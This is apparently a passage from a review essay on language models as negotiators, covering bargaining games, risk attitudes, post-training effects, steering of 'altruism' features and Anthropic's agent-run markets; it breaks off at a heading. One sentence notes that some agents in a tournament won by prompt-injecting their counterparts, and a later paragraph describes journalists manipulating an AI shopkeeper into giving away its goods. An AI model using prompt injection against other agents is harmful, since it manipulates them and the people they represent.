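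Suppose each deal divides $100. A warm agent that closes 90% of its deals and gets $45 from each earns $40.50 on average. A cold agent that gets $55 but closes only 70% earns $38.50. If the cold agent closed 80%, it would earn $44, more than the warm one. The warm agent's advantage therefore depends on how often the cold one fails to agree, although a press release from MIT Sloan presented warm agents as consistently outperforming cold ones.

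The warm agents' worse terms may also partly reflect which negotiations they completed. If they reach deals in difficult negotiations where other agents would have failed, their average will include more of the difficult ones. Warmth also wasn't randomly assigned, so people who write warm prompts may write better prompts in other respects. Vaccaro and colleagues found that some agents also did well through prompt injection, which means putting instructions to the other model in a message, a tactic with no close equivalent among people.

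### Whether models concede too much

In the chip-trading game, Qian and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave away far more chips than it received. The house sale results also suggest that models concede too much, but only as sellers. When a model bargains with itself over a fixed surplus, one side gains whatever the other gives away, so the average share is always half. Such a test can show that a model is weak in one role, but not that it concedes too much in general.

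*TERMS-Bench* avoids this problem because every model faced the same program. GPT-4o mini reached a deal in only 52% of the cases where one was possible, and earned 19% of the surplus. The other 12 models, which included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a deal at least 95% of the time and earned between 52% and 69% of the surplus. These results contradict Shah and colleagues' conclusion, based on four small models, that better models don't negotiate better.

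All 12 newer models got more than half of the surplus, so they did not concede too much compared with an equal split. But Zhang and colleagues also estimated the best possible strategy against the program, and their figures imply that it would have won roughly nine tenths of the surplus in the same deals. Compared with that strategy, even the best models gave up about a quarter of what they could have won.

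Wrong estimates of the program's hidden traits could explain this, so the researchers gave some models the correct probabilities for those traits. For Opus 4.7, this closed only 1% of the gap to the estimated best strategy. When the researchers revealed the actual traits, Opus 4.7 beat that strategy by almost a third of the original gap. It therefore seems to have lost money because it lacked information about the actual traits. GPT-4o mini gained little even with that information, so its problem was how it bargained.

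Liang and Xu found that a model's share of the surplus depended heavily on its role and the company that made it. When models played against themselves, buyers got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen would look like a hard bargainer if tested only as a buyer, but it was correspondingly weak as a seller, and its most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to other companies' models.

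Instructions can also affect how models bargain. Among the factors Liang and Xu varied, the patience they assigned to each side in the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in how models split the surplus. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), where agents traded books on behalf of employees, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions. The two findings are compatible, because a number that directly sets how much a side loses by waiting is a much stronger instruction than advice about style.

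*PieArena* (2026) reports that several newer models matched or exceeded top business students on cases from business-school negotiation courses. This result and GPT-5.1's 97% share as a first mover suggest that only some models concede too much, and only in some roles. But Erdogan and colleagues told their models to maximise their own gains, and Bergemann and colleagues also supplied bargaining advice, so a model without such instructions might still concede more.

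## Attitudes to risk in language models and the causes of their concessions

A model may accept a poor price to avoid ending with no deal. If caution is the reason, the model should also avoid risk outside bargaining. Researchers can test this by having it choose between a gamble and a certain sum.

### Choices between gambles

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models choose between a guaranteed sum and a coin flip, with gains and losses of up to £12. Five of the models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 nano) behaved almost like risk-neutral players. They took the coin flip at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average than the guaranteed sum, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less.

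Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the averages less closely, accepting 84% of the better gambles and 11% of the worse ones. GPT-4o mini accepted more than half of the worse gambles, so it showed little caution. Llama 4 Maverick turned down two thirds of the better gambles and is the only model that looks very cautious. But it also accepted 23% of the worse ones, and no standard theory of choice fitted its answers well, so its choices may not have depended on the risk at all.

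When the two options were worth the same on average, most models chose the certain sum 62% to 89% of the time. This is only mildly cautious, because choosing the certain sum in these cases does not lower the average payoff. Their other choices suggest that most of these models would not give up much money for certainty.

The models also showed little loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Their estimated weights on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times the weight on equal gains, compared with 1.96 in a recent meta-analysis of human studies. With a weight near 2, a typical person would refuse a coin flip that could win $150 or lose $100.

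Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The models fell into two groups. Those trained to reason before answering, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose much as a risk-neutral player would, one who always picks the gamble with the highest average payoff. Their correlations with that player were 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models, which lack that training, had correlations below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, whose correlation with the risk-neutral player was only 0.14. That figure is unusually low, probably because the study used just three pairs of gambles, modelled on problems that tend to lead people away from the risk-neutral choice.

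Tak and colleagues likewise found that models chose more consistently when they wrote out their reasoning first. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-4B nearly always took the option that was worth more on average. But it strongly preferred a bet with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it may matter more for bargaining than risk aversion does, because nobody tells a real proposer how likely each offer is to succeed.

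Language models have no single attitude to risk, and results vary by task. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), a GPT model and a Gemini model were more risk-averse than people, while Claude, DeepSeek and a second OpenAI model sought risk. Newer reasoning models, however, are mostly close to neutral when they are given the odds.

### How stable the choices are

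The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places or when the prompt described the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Reasoning models hardly reacted to either change. People were also fairly consistent, more so than the conversational models.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. All the leading models moved away from the risk-neutral choice, the conversational ones by a large amount, while people moved slightly towards it. A negotiator usually has to judge the odds from earlier offers and refusals, so a model that handles stated odds well could still misjudge risk in a negotiation.

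Small changes to the prompt can reverse a finding. Corazzini and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-32B gave losses 1.54 times the weight of gains, which is mild loss aversion. When they told the model that it was Joseph or Kelly, the figure fell to 0.80 for both names, meaning that it gave losses less weight than gains.

The wording of a problem can also affect a model more than its choices show. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a model called Jev chose the certain option in all but 15 of 1,000 answers to a classic problem about gains and losses, so the wording seemed to make little difference. The probabilities behind those answers shifted much more. In an edited version of the problem, the loss wording lowered the probability Jev gave the risky option by about 11 percentage points on average, although Jev still chose the certain option every time. People usually do the opposite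 and take more risks to avoid losses.

A model's description of how bad a failed deal would feel is also weak evidence that it would make concessions to avoid one. When Marks and Vollberg had models rate how they would feel about single wins and losses, nearly all rated gains more intensely than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash gave large gains the top rating but put large losses only about halfway from neutral to the lowest rating. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the same models chose between gambles.

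### Gambling and bargaining by the same model

If caution explained generous offers, the models that avoid gambles would also offer the most. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct comparison in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*. They gave four models the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a "bomb" game, in which a player earns money for every box she opens but loses everything if one of them contains a bomb. Qwen2.5-7B took more risk than people did in the bomb game and also offered more than people did in the ultimatum game. Caution can't explain that combination, but Qwen2.5-7B is only one small model, and four models are too few to show whether caution and generous offers go together.

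Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, also used one model, Llama 3.3 70B, for both a lottery and an ultimatum game. They altered the model's internal activity to change its risk-taking in the lottery and its altruism in the ultimatum game. In the ultimatum game the model was the responder, who takes no risk because she knows what she will get from either answer. A direct test of whether caution raises the model's offers would be to make it more willing to take risks and see whether it offers less as the proposer.

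Separate studies of the same models also provide little evidence that caution explains how much they concede. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both chose gambles much as a risk-neutral player would. Yet in Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum game, DeepSeek-R1 offered 4% of the money and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered 37%. The models' attitudes to gambles with stated odds are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

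A language model might make a generous offer because it is cautious, because it has some regard for the other party, because it has a wrong belief about which offers will succeed, or because post-training made it agreeable. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model.

### Caution as a product of post-training

A model that concedes only out of caution should give nothing in a dictator game and choose the safe option in a lottery with the same odds. The lottery results make this explanation unlikely for most recent reasoning models, but an older experiment suggested that post-training could make a model very cautious.

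Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, trained copies of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on examples of harmless, helpful or honest answers, and one copy on all three. The original model had little previous training of this kind. When asked about its attitude to risk, it mostly answered that it was risk-neutral, while the copy trained on all three answered that it was risk-averse 98% of the time. That copy also put less money into risky investments, and prompting it to be risk-loving did not easily undo the change.

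Their investment question can't show how strong this caution was. The model had $10 and could put any part of it into an asset that was equally likely to double or become worthless. The average return was zero, so a risk-neutral investor would be equally happy investing any amount, while a very slightly cautious one would invest nothing. A large fall in investment could therefore reflect a tiny change in attitude.

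Later comparisons did not find that post-training generally makes models cautious. Ge and colleagues tested open models at successive stages of post-training. They found no systematic effect of training on preferred answers or of rewarding success on tasks that a program can check. Training for mathematical reasoning, however, brought models closer to risk neutrality. They suggest that the difference may arise when a model first learns to imitate example answers. The Mistral result shows that some training data can make a small model call itself cautious, but it is a poor guide to the models people now use.

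### Wrong beliefs about acceptance

If a proposer overestimates how often responders refuse low offers, it will offer more than it needs to. It should stop once it learns the true odds, and it should give nothing as a dictator.

The simplest check is to have the model predict what other players will do. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with GPT-4o in prisoner's dilemmas where one player moves first. GPT-4o cooperated about 95% of the time as the first player but predicted that others would do so only 50% of the time, which suggests that its cooperation did not come from assuming that everyone cooperates. The same method would work in the ultimatum game.

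Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether post-training makes models worse at predicting what people do. They took 120 pairs of open models, each pair made up of the versions before and after post-training. They gave both versions the record of a game up to the point where a person had to decide, for example, whether to accept an offer. They then compared the probability each version gave to "accept" with what the person did.

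| Decisions to predict | Version before post-training did better | Version after post-training did better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, all rounds | 75 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Bargaining, first round | 32 pairs | 61 pairs |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 pairs | 4 pairs |
| Single-round games | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

(The totals differ because the comparison left out pairs that predicted too poorly or rarely gave a usable answer.)

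Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting how people react to a history of offers, but better at predicting how they react to a single offer. Wrong predictions about people's reactions could therefore explain poor concessions in a long price negotiation more easily than generous offers in an ultimatum game.

However, the comparison would miss the error that matters most here, which is consistently underestimating how likely people are to accept offers. Shapira and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its predictions and people's decisions. If a model's estimates were all 20 percentage points too low, its correlation would be just as high, but it would offer too much. To detect this, researchers need to compare the predicted acceptance rates with the actual ones.

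A model that overestimates people's caution would have a reason to demand more from them, because in Nash's bargaining theory a more cautious opponent settles for less. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini predict how survey participants in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing would choose between lotteries. Both models predicted more caution than the participants showed.

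### Memorised experiments

A model's beliefs about responders may come from published research. Its training data probably includes many reports that people offer about 40% in the ultimatum game and often refuse offers below 20%. DeepSeek-R1 cited such findings in its reasoning before one of its offers.

Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models retrieve the textbook solution to a famous game instead of working it out. But the textbook solution to the ultimatum game is to offer almost nothing, and Teo concludes from a survey of the literature that models divide money more equally than people do. If models are retrieving something, it is more likely to be what people did in the experiments. Teo suggests describing the same game in unfamiliar words, which would still be a useful check. If the offers changed, the model had probably been reacting to the familiar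 version.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show how easily a research abstract can sway a model's choices. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B a series of coin flips that could win $6 or lose various amounts. Beforehand, some copies read the abstract of a meta-analysis that found strong loss aversion in people, and others read one that found almost none. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after the first abstract and 1.04 times after the second, compared with 1.09 when it had read neither. Qwen moved in the same direction, but only from 1.05 to 1.17.

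The models may have copied the participants because the prompt told them to answer using only the information provided. In another experiment without this problem, the models read about an invented study in which people either avoided or accepted bets that could lose money, and then made their own choices. They again followed the people in the study. It made almost no difference whether the invented study had 43 participants or 10,583.

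The experiments show that a model can choose as if it were loss-averse just because it has read in its prompt that people are. A model could likewise offer 40% because it has read that people do, without being cautious or caring about the responder. But the experiments don't show how strongly a model follows research that it saw only in training.

### Regard for the other party

If a model has regard for the other party, it should share money even when the other party cannot refuse, and the amount it gives should depend on how much the other party receives. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) reports that models often show a strong preference for fairness in the dictator game, but that the system prompt, the text that sets a model's role, strongly affects how much they give.

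Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of such gifts inside Llama 3.1 8B. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret because they mix many ideas together. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise.

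To find the features involved in giving, they wrote two dictator-game prompts that differed in one word, calling the model either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49% of the money when called generous, 22% when called selfish, and 46% when the prompt used neither word.

Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the selfish activations from the generous ones. If δ is this difference in one layer and **d** is the direction of a feature, the feature's score is:

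score = δ · **d**

The score is large and positive if the feature points the same way as the difference, and negative if it points the opposite way. They repeated the scoring with eight variations of the prompts, changing the sum of money or using words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept only features that scored highly with the same sign every time, then selected the top 2,048 out of more than 8 million.

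To see whether these features caused the giving, they ran the generous prompt again but replaced some of the features' values with those from the selfish prompt. Replacing the features most active in reasoning problems lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for those most active in quick judgements and 0.6 for other features chosen at random. The two prompts had produced gifts 27 points apart, so the reasoning features account for a little over a third of the difference.

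They also combined the differences into one direction that they could add to the model's activations under a neutral prompt. Adding it increased gifts and ultimatum offers, and subtracting it reduced them. In a trust game, the experimenter triples any money that one player sends, and the recipient can return some of it. The model normally sent 16% of its money, compared with 43% when they added the direction and 3% when they subtracted it.

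These interventions are good evidence that the features affect the model's choices, but "altruism" may be the wrong name for them. Adding the same direction also raised the lowest offer the model would accept as a responder. If the model cared more about the proposer's money, it should have accepted lower offers. A stronger preference for equal splits would explain both changes.

In every one of these games, the model stated how much to give, contribute or demand, so the more generous or fair-minded answer was also the larger number. Some of the features promote words such as "zero" and "minimal", and others promote "split" and "50", so part of the effect could come simply from raising the number that the model writes. Zhang and colleagues checked for this with three arithmetic puzzles, where the answers hardly changed. But a puzzle has one correct answer, and moving a model away from it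 may take a much larger push. A better check would be to ask the model how much money to keep. If the features represent generosity, adding them should make that number smaller.

### A habit of agreeableness

Post-training rewards answers that people like, and people may like answers that sound kind or cooperative. A model could then learn to make generous offers as a matter of style. Post-training might also teach a model to care about what others receive, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. But when generosity helps nobody, a model that cares about the other party should keep the money, while a model that is generous out of habit may still give it away.

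The prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-4o provide some evidence of such a habit. With the original prompt, GPT-4o cooperated 95% of the time even after the other player had defected. A refined prompt cut this to 2%, but first movers still cooperated 97% of the time. The cooperation that disappeared may have been a habit, or it may have come from a misunderstanding of the original instructions.

*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) attributes GPT-4o's behaviour in the ultimatum game to post-training because the behaviour changed little when the researchers rewrote the prompts. But a tendency learned from ordinary text could be just as stable. Researchers would have to compare the model before and after post-training to show where the behaviour came from.

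Post-training is not the only source of models' tendency to rate gains more intensely than losses, because a version of Llama 3.1 405B without post-training did the same in Marks and Vollberg's rating task. Shapira and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the idea that post-training makes models kinder in general. In single-round games, it moved models' predictions closer to the game-theoretic solution, which is often selfish. Neither study had models with and without post-training make their own offers, so the link between post-training and generous offers is still plausible speculation.

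### A test of the four explanations

Suppose a model offers $5 out of $10 in an ordinary ultimatum game. To find out why, a researcher could give it three more tasks with the same sum, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.

The first task is an ultimatum game in which the prompt states how often responders accept each offer. The second is a lottery with the same odds and the same amounts for the model, but no other player. For these odds, suppose that responders refuse everything below $2:

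| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Model keeps | Average earnings | Certainty equivalent with square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 70% | $8 | $5.60 | $3.92 |
| $3 | 78% | $7 | $5.46 | $4.26 |
| $4 | 88% | $6 | $5.28 | $4.65 |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 | $5.00 |

A selfish, risk-neutral model offers $2. With square-root utility it offers $5, so these odds would reveal even moderate caution.

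The third task is a dictator game, which the researcher runs in two versions. In one, the other player receives the gift. In the other, the prompt explains that any money the model gives away will be destroyed. The four explanations then predict different results:

| Reason for the original $5 offer | Ultimatum game with stated odds | Lottery | Dictator game | Dictator game, gift destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
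| Caution | Offers $5 | Takes the certain $5 | Gives $0 | Gives $0 |
| Wrong belief | Offers $2 | Takes the 70% chance of $8 | Gives $0 | Gives $0 |
| Regard for the other party | Offers $5 | Takes the 70% chance of $8 | Gives $5, or $0 if the regard is weak | Gives $0 |
| Agreeable habit | Offers $5 | Takes the 70% chance of $8 | Gives $5 | Gives $5 |

Comparing the first two tasks can detect regard that is too weak to show up in the dictator game. With these odds, even a beta of 0.2 in the Fehr-Schmidt model makes a risk-neutral proposer offer $5.

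An aversion to unknown odds could be mistaken for a wrong belief about them, because stating the odds would lower the offer in both cases. To tell them apart, the researcher could ask the model to estimate the acceptance rates, then run the game again with those estimates as the stated odds. The model should still offer $5 if the cause was a wrong belief, but less if it was an aversion to unknown odds.

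An unfamiliar story and an unusual sum of money in the prompt would make it harder for the model to recognise a famous experiment. The researcher should vary the order of the options, because the order affects conversational models, and use the same answer format throughout. When Wang and colleagues switched from open answers to multiple choice, all four of their models changed their behaviour in about half of the games.

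Repeating the test with the model acting for a user would also help. Llama 3.3 70B offered far less when it advised a person than when it played for itself, so the reason for its generosity when playing for itself may not apply when it advises someone.

For an open model, the researcher can run the same tasks on the version without post-training to see whether the habit existed before post-training. That version needs a rigid answer format. When Shapira and colleagues used looser formats, the probability such models assigned to usable answers fell from about 90% to less than 10%.

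## People bargaining against language models and through them

Responders in the ultimatum game accept lower offers from a random device than from a person who gains from a low offer. A language model is harder to classify as either, because it writes like a person and has no use for money, but may be acting for someone who gains from a low offer.

Before language models, people were fairly lenient towards machines. In *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Alan Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they accepted or refused proposed splits of $10. Each player saw ten offers that seemed to come from people and ten from a computer, with the same amounts in both sets. Players refused offers of $1 and $2 more often when they thought a person had made them. Unfair offers from people also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain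 region associated with pain and disgust.

Either anger at a greedy person or inequity aversion would explain the difference. If nobody collects the computer's $8, a responder who accepts $2 doesn't end up with less than anyone else.

Recent experiments with AI suggest the opposite. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) cites two of them. In one, by Dvorak and colleagues, responders raised the minimum offer they would accept when a language model made the offer. In the other, by Borthakur and colleagues, people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than the same offers from a person, and reported more negative emotions afterwards.

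The most likely reason for the reversal is that people now think a person is behind the machine's offers. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people can see a low offer as an attempt to exploit them, and that people sometimes use machines to avoid blame for such offers. But machines and people's feelings about them have also changed since 2003, which could explain the reversal instead. An experimenter could separate these explanations by having the same model make the same offers and varying only whether its share goes to a person or to nobody.

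### What people consider appropriate

Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people apply different norms to machines. In their first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game, using a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Half read that a person had chosen the split, and half read that a person had left the choice to a language model.

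Participants earned an extra £0.50 if their answer to a randomly chosen question matched the most common answer in their group. Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed this method, which gives people a reason to report what they think others approve of rather than their own opinion. Because the researcher measures the norm separately from the behaviour, the method also partly answers Fehr and Schmidt's complaint that an appeal to social norms can explain almost any result.

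A simple model shows how a norm could affect giving. If *x* is what a dictator keeps, *c* is what he gives and *c\** is the gift that the norm prescribes, his utility when he gives less than the norm is:

*U* = *x* − γ(*c* − *c\**)²

Gamma is the weight a dictator puts on following the norm. If the norm is £5 and his gamma is 0.4, his utility is 5 from giving £5, 5.6 from giving £4 and 5.4 from giving £3, so he gives £4. The linear Fehr-Schmidt model can't produce a £4 gift here, because its dictators give either half or nothing.

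A second experiment covered the ultimatum game, for a total of 2,658 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States. There were three main findings:

- When the recipient had no veto, people rated offers from a machine as less appropriate than offers from a person, although the most common answer stayed the same.
- People considered it more appropriate to refuse an offer from a machine than one from a person.
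- A refusal was no less appropriate when it came from a machine.

So people seem to object more to a machine that divides money than to one that turns down a bad offer. The ratings don't measure how often people would refuse, but they are consistent with the higher refusal rates in the other recent experiments.

If people rejected low offers from models more often than from other people, the best offer for a selfish model would change. Suppose people accept $4 out of $10 from another person 95% of the time, but from a model only 80% of the time (both figures are invented). An even split earns the proposer $5 for certain. A selfish person should offer $4, because that earns $5.70 on average. The same offer would earn a selfish model only $4.80, so it should offer half.

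### What people expect a model to do

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied expectations with a guessing game instead of bargaining. Three players each pick a whole number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Players who expect each other to reason perfectly all choose zero, because at any higher average somebody could do better by choosing a lower number.

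The players were 72 students at a British university. They chose 29 on average when their two opponents were other students, and 23 when the opponents were ChatGPT and Claude. The share who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the models, six said the models could reason their way to zero, and four said the models would cooperate so that everyone could share the prize.

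In fact, both models (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2) chose 50. The students' mistake didn't hurt them, since any guess below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. In an ultimatum game, the same mistake could lose them money. A student who thinks a model reasons like a game theorist should offer it almost nothing, but a model like Mistral 7B, with its average threshold of 47%, would refuse.

The students always played against people before they played against the models, so some of the fall from 29 to 23 may come from practice. In three of the four sessions, they had several rounds of practice before the relevant game against people. In those sessions, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. The rise in zeros was about as large as in the full sample, but was also not significant.

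People who negotiate with a model in conversation can learn how it behaves as they go. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (2026) covers hiring negotiations between AI agents and either simulated or real users. In the simulations, the user's personality affected the results most, and changes to the AI made little difference. With real people, personality mattered much less, and the AI's transparency had strong but mixed effects that depended on the stakes. Simulated users may exaggerate the role of personality because their prompts assign them one, as with the selfish and fair personas that Ferraz and colleagues wrote for the ultimatum game.

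Some people look for ways to get a model to give things away. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* persuaded an AI shopkeeper to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. In an earlier experiment at Anthropic, a Claude model ran a small shop for the staff and sold metal cubes at a loss. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

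These are anecdotes, and many of the customers were trying to make the shopkeeper misbehave. Still, they show a weakness that a benchmark can miss. In *TERMS-Bench*, 12 of 13 models never accepted a losing deal, but their opponent was a program that followed fixed rules and couldn't make up reasons for them to give goods away.

### A market run by agents

A person can also let a model bargain for them. The person or organisation an agent negotiates for is called its principal. The agents in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament had no principal who would be affected by the deal, but those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) traded real belongings.

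In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each employee had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised goods, haggled and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without checking with anyone. In the market whose deals were honored, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods.

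Anthropic ran four versions of this market at once, and only revealed afterwards which one was real. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Because the same people offered the same goods each time, Anthropic could estimate the effect of the model:

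| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price of the same item when sold by Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | $3.64 higher |
| Price received as a seller, using all four markets | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid as a buyer, using all four markets | $2.45 lower |

The average price was about $20, so a buyer or seller with a better model gained roughly 12% to 13% of that per deal. A few differences were much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

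Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. That comparison exaggerates the effect of a weak buyer because it doesn't hold the goods constant. When Anthropic compared prices for the same items, Haiku buyers paid $2.45 more than Opus buyers, less than half of the $5.55 gap. Even that estimate could be too high, because the agents chose which deals to pursue and Opus may be better at finding bargains as well as at haggling.

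### Whether people noticed

Anthropic asked participants to rate each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. People with Opus were 0.2 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic concluded that people with Haiku, the weaker model, didn't notice their disadvantage.

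The fairness ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions could also average near 4. The real market averaged about five deals per person, so someone represented by Haiku would have lost about $13 in total compared with a similar person represented by Opus. A loss that small is easy to overlook when it is spread over unrelated goods.

In a more direct test, 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, which is not significantly different from an even split. But if 70% of people actually preferred the Opus results, a test with 28 people would detect it only about half the time. People may also have ranked the results by which goods they got instead of by the prices.

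The participants could see the results of all four markets when they made these judgements. In an ordinary market, a seller whose agent gets $38 for a bicycle never learns that another agent would have got $65, so feeling that the deal was fair would do little to protect the seller from a weak agent. This matters more when one agent handles many deals. Liang and Xu point out that firms could use agents to bargain with suppliers too small to be worth an employee's time, which would repeat any consistent error across all of those contracts.

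### Instructions to be tough or nice

Some employees told Claude to negotiate hard and start low. Others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, and one asked for a friendly agent so he wouldn't come across as a haggler. Claude later read the interviews and classified each person's instructions as aggressive or not.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. After accounting for the asking prices, Anthropic found no significant effect of aggressiveness on sale price. Aggressive sellers were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

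With 69 people and one rough label for each, Anthropic could easily have missed a moderate effect. The $6 also suggests that toughness does affect the outcome when a principal expresses it as a price. An agent is unlikely to misread a seller's instruction to ask for $60 instead of $40, but it has to decide for itself what "negotiate hard" means.

The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee, Rowan, asked for an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and his agent bargained for the folding bicycle in character. The seller's agent asked for $75, Rowan's offered $55, and the seller's proposed splitting the difference at $65, which Rowan's accepted. The instructions that Anthropic describes did not call for splitting the difference. The agents seem to have reproduced a human bargaining habit, the preference for the midpoint that Keniston and colleagues found among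 car dealers and rickshaw drivers.

### Trading books

Agents also need to know what their principals want. In Project Deal, one person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. *Project Swap*, the follow-up Anthropic published in September 2026, let researchers measure how well agents understood people's tastes. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade the book for one they would enjoy.

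Each participant also ranked ten books, and so did the agent. The agent agreed with its principal about which of two books was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good after such a short chat, but it means the agent got about 27 of the 45 possible pairs right instead of 22 or 23.

Anthropic then reran each office's market dozens of times to compare the effects of models and instructions. The model mattered more than the instructions. The markets fell short of the best possible result mostly because agents lacked information about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

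An agent's generosity is hard to detect from the result alone. If an agent accepts a book its principal likes less so that another reader can have a better one, the principal ends up with the same book as if the agent had misjudged their taste. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to check whether the agent itself ranked the book it accepted below the one it gave up.

### Writing a negotiator's instructions

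Participants in Project Deal gave their agents brief instructions about goods they valued to different degrees. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra gave all participants the same task and paid them according to how well their agents did it.

Participants wrote instructions for an agent that would negotiate the price of a used 2020 Toyota Camry against other participants' agents. The seller could get $18,000 by trading the car in, and the buyer could get the same car from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Each person wrote one set of instructions for the buyer and one for the seller, and could test them in simulated negotiations as often as they liked. The bonus was the person's average surplus from the two roles divided by 1,000, so someone who settled at $20,000 in both would earn $2. Other people negotiated the same sale directly with each other.

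The results varied at least as much between agents as between people. *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) summary of a talk by Imas, attributes 73% of the variation to differences between the people who wrote the agents' instructions, rather than to randomness in the model. Differences in the text of the prompts explained 63%, and the personal characteristics that the researchers had measured explained 17%. These figures overlap because a person's characteristics affect what they write.

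The strongest predictors among those characteristics were demographics, negotiating experience and how the person had behaved in other games. The agents weren't told these things about their principals, so the information could only have reached them through the prompts.

A person's traits don't necessarily affect a negotiation in the same way when an agent bargains for them. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports a gap between men's and women's results when they negotiated in person, and the gap reversed when agents negotiated for them. The paper also describes large differences in "machine fluency", the ability to write instructions that make an agent pursue one's goal. A good negotiator who writes poor instructions could therefore do worse through an agent than a poor negotiator who writes good ones.

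Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, while Anthropic found that the model mattered and aggressive instructions did not. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic tested one feature of the instructions, whereas Imas and colleagues measured everything that differed between one person's prompt and another's. Participants in the Imas study also wrote entire strategies and could revise them after seeing how the strategies performed. A fair comparison would use a weak and a strong model in both experiments and measure all the variation between the people the models represent in each.

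People can also delegate only part of a negotiation. Zhu and colleagues added AI help to the three-player chip game. Participants could use an adviser that suggested trades, a coach that commented on their own ideas, or a delegate that traded for them. They liked the adviser best but earned the most with the delegate. If people keep control for its own sake, they may end up with worse trades.

### Whether fairness and caution carry over

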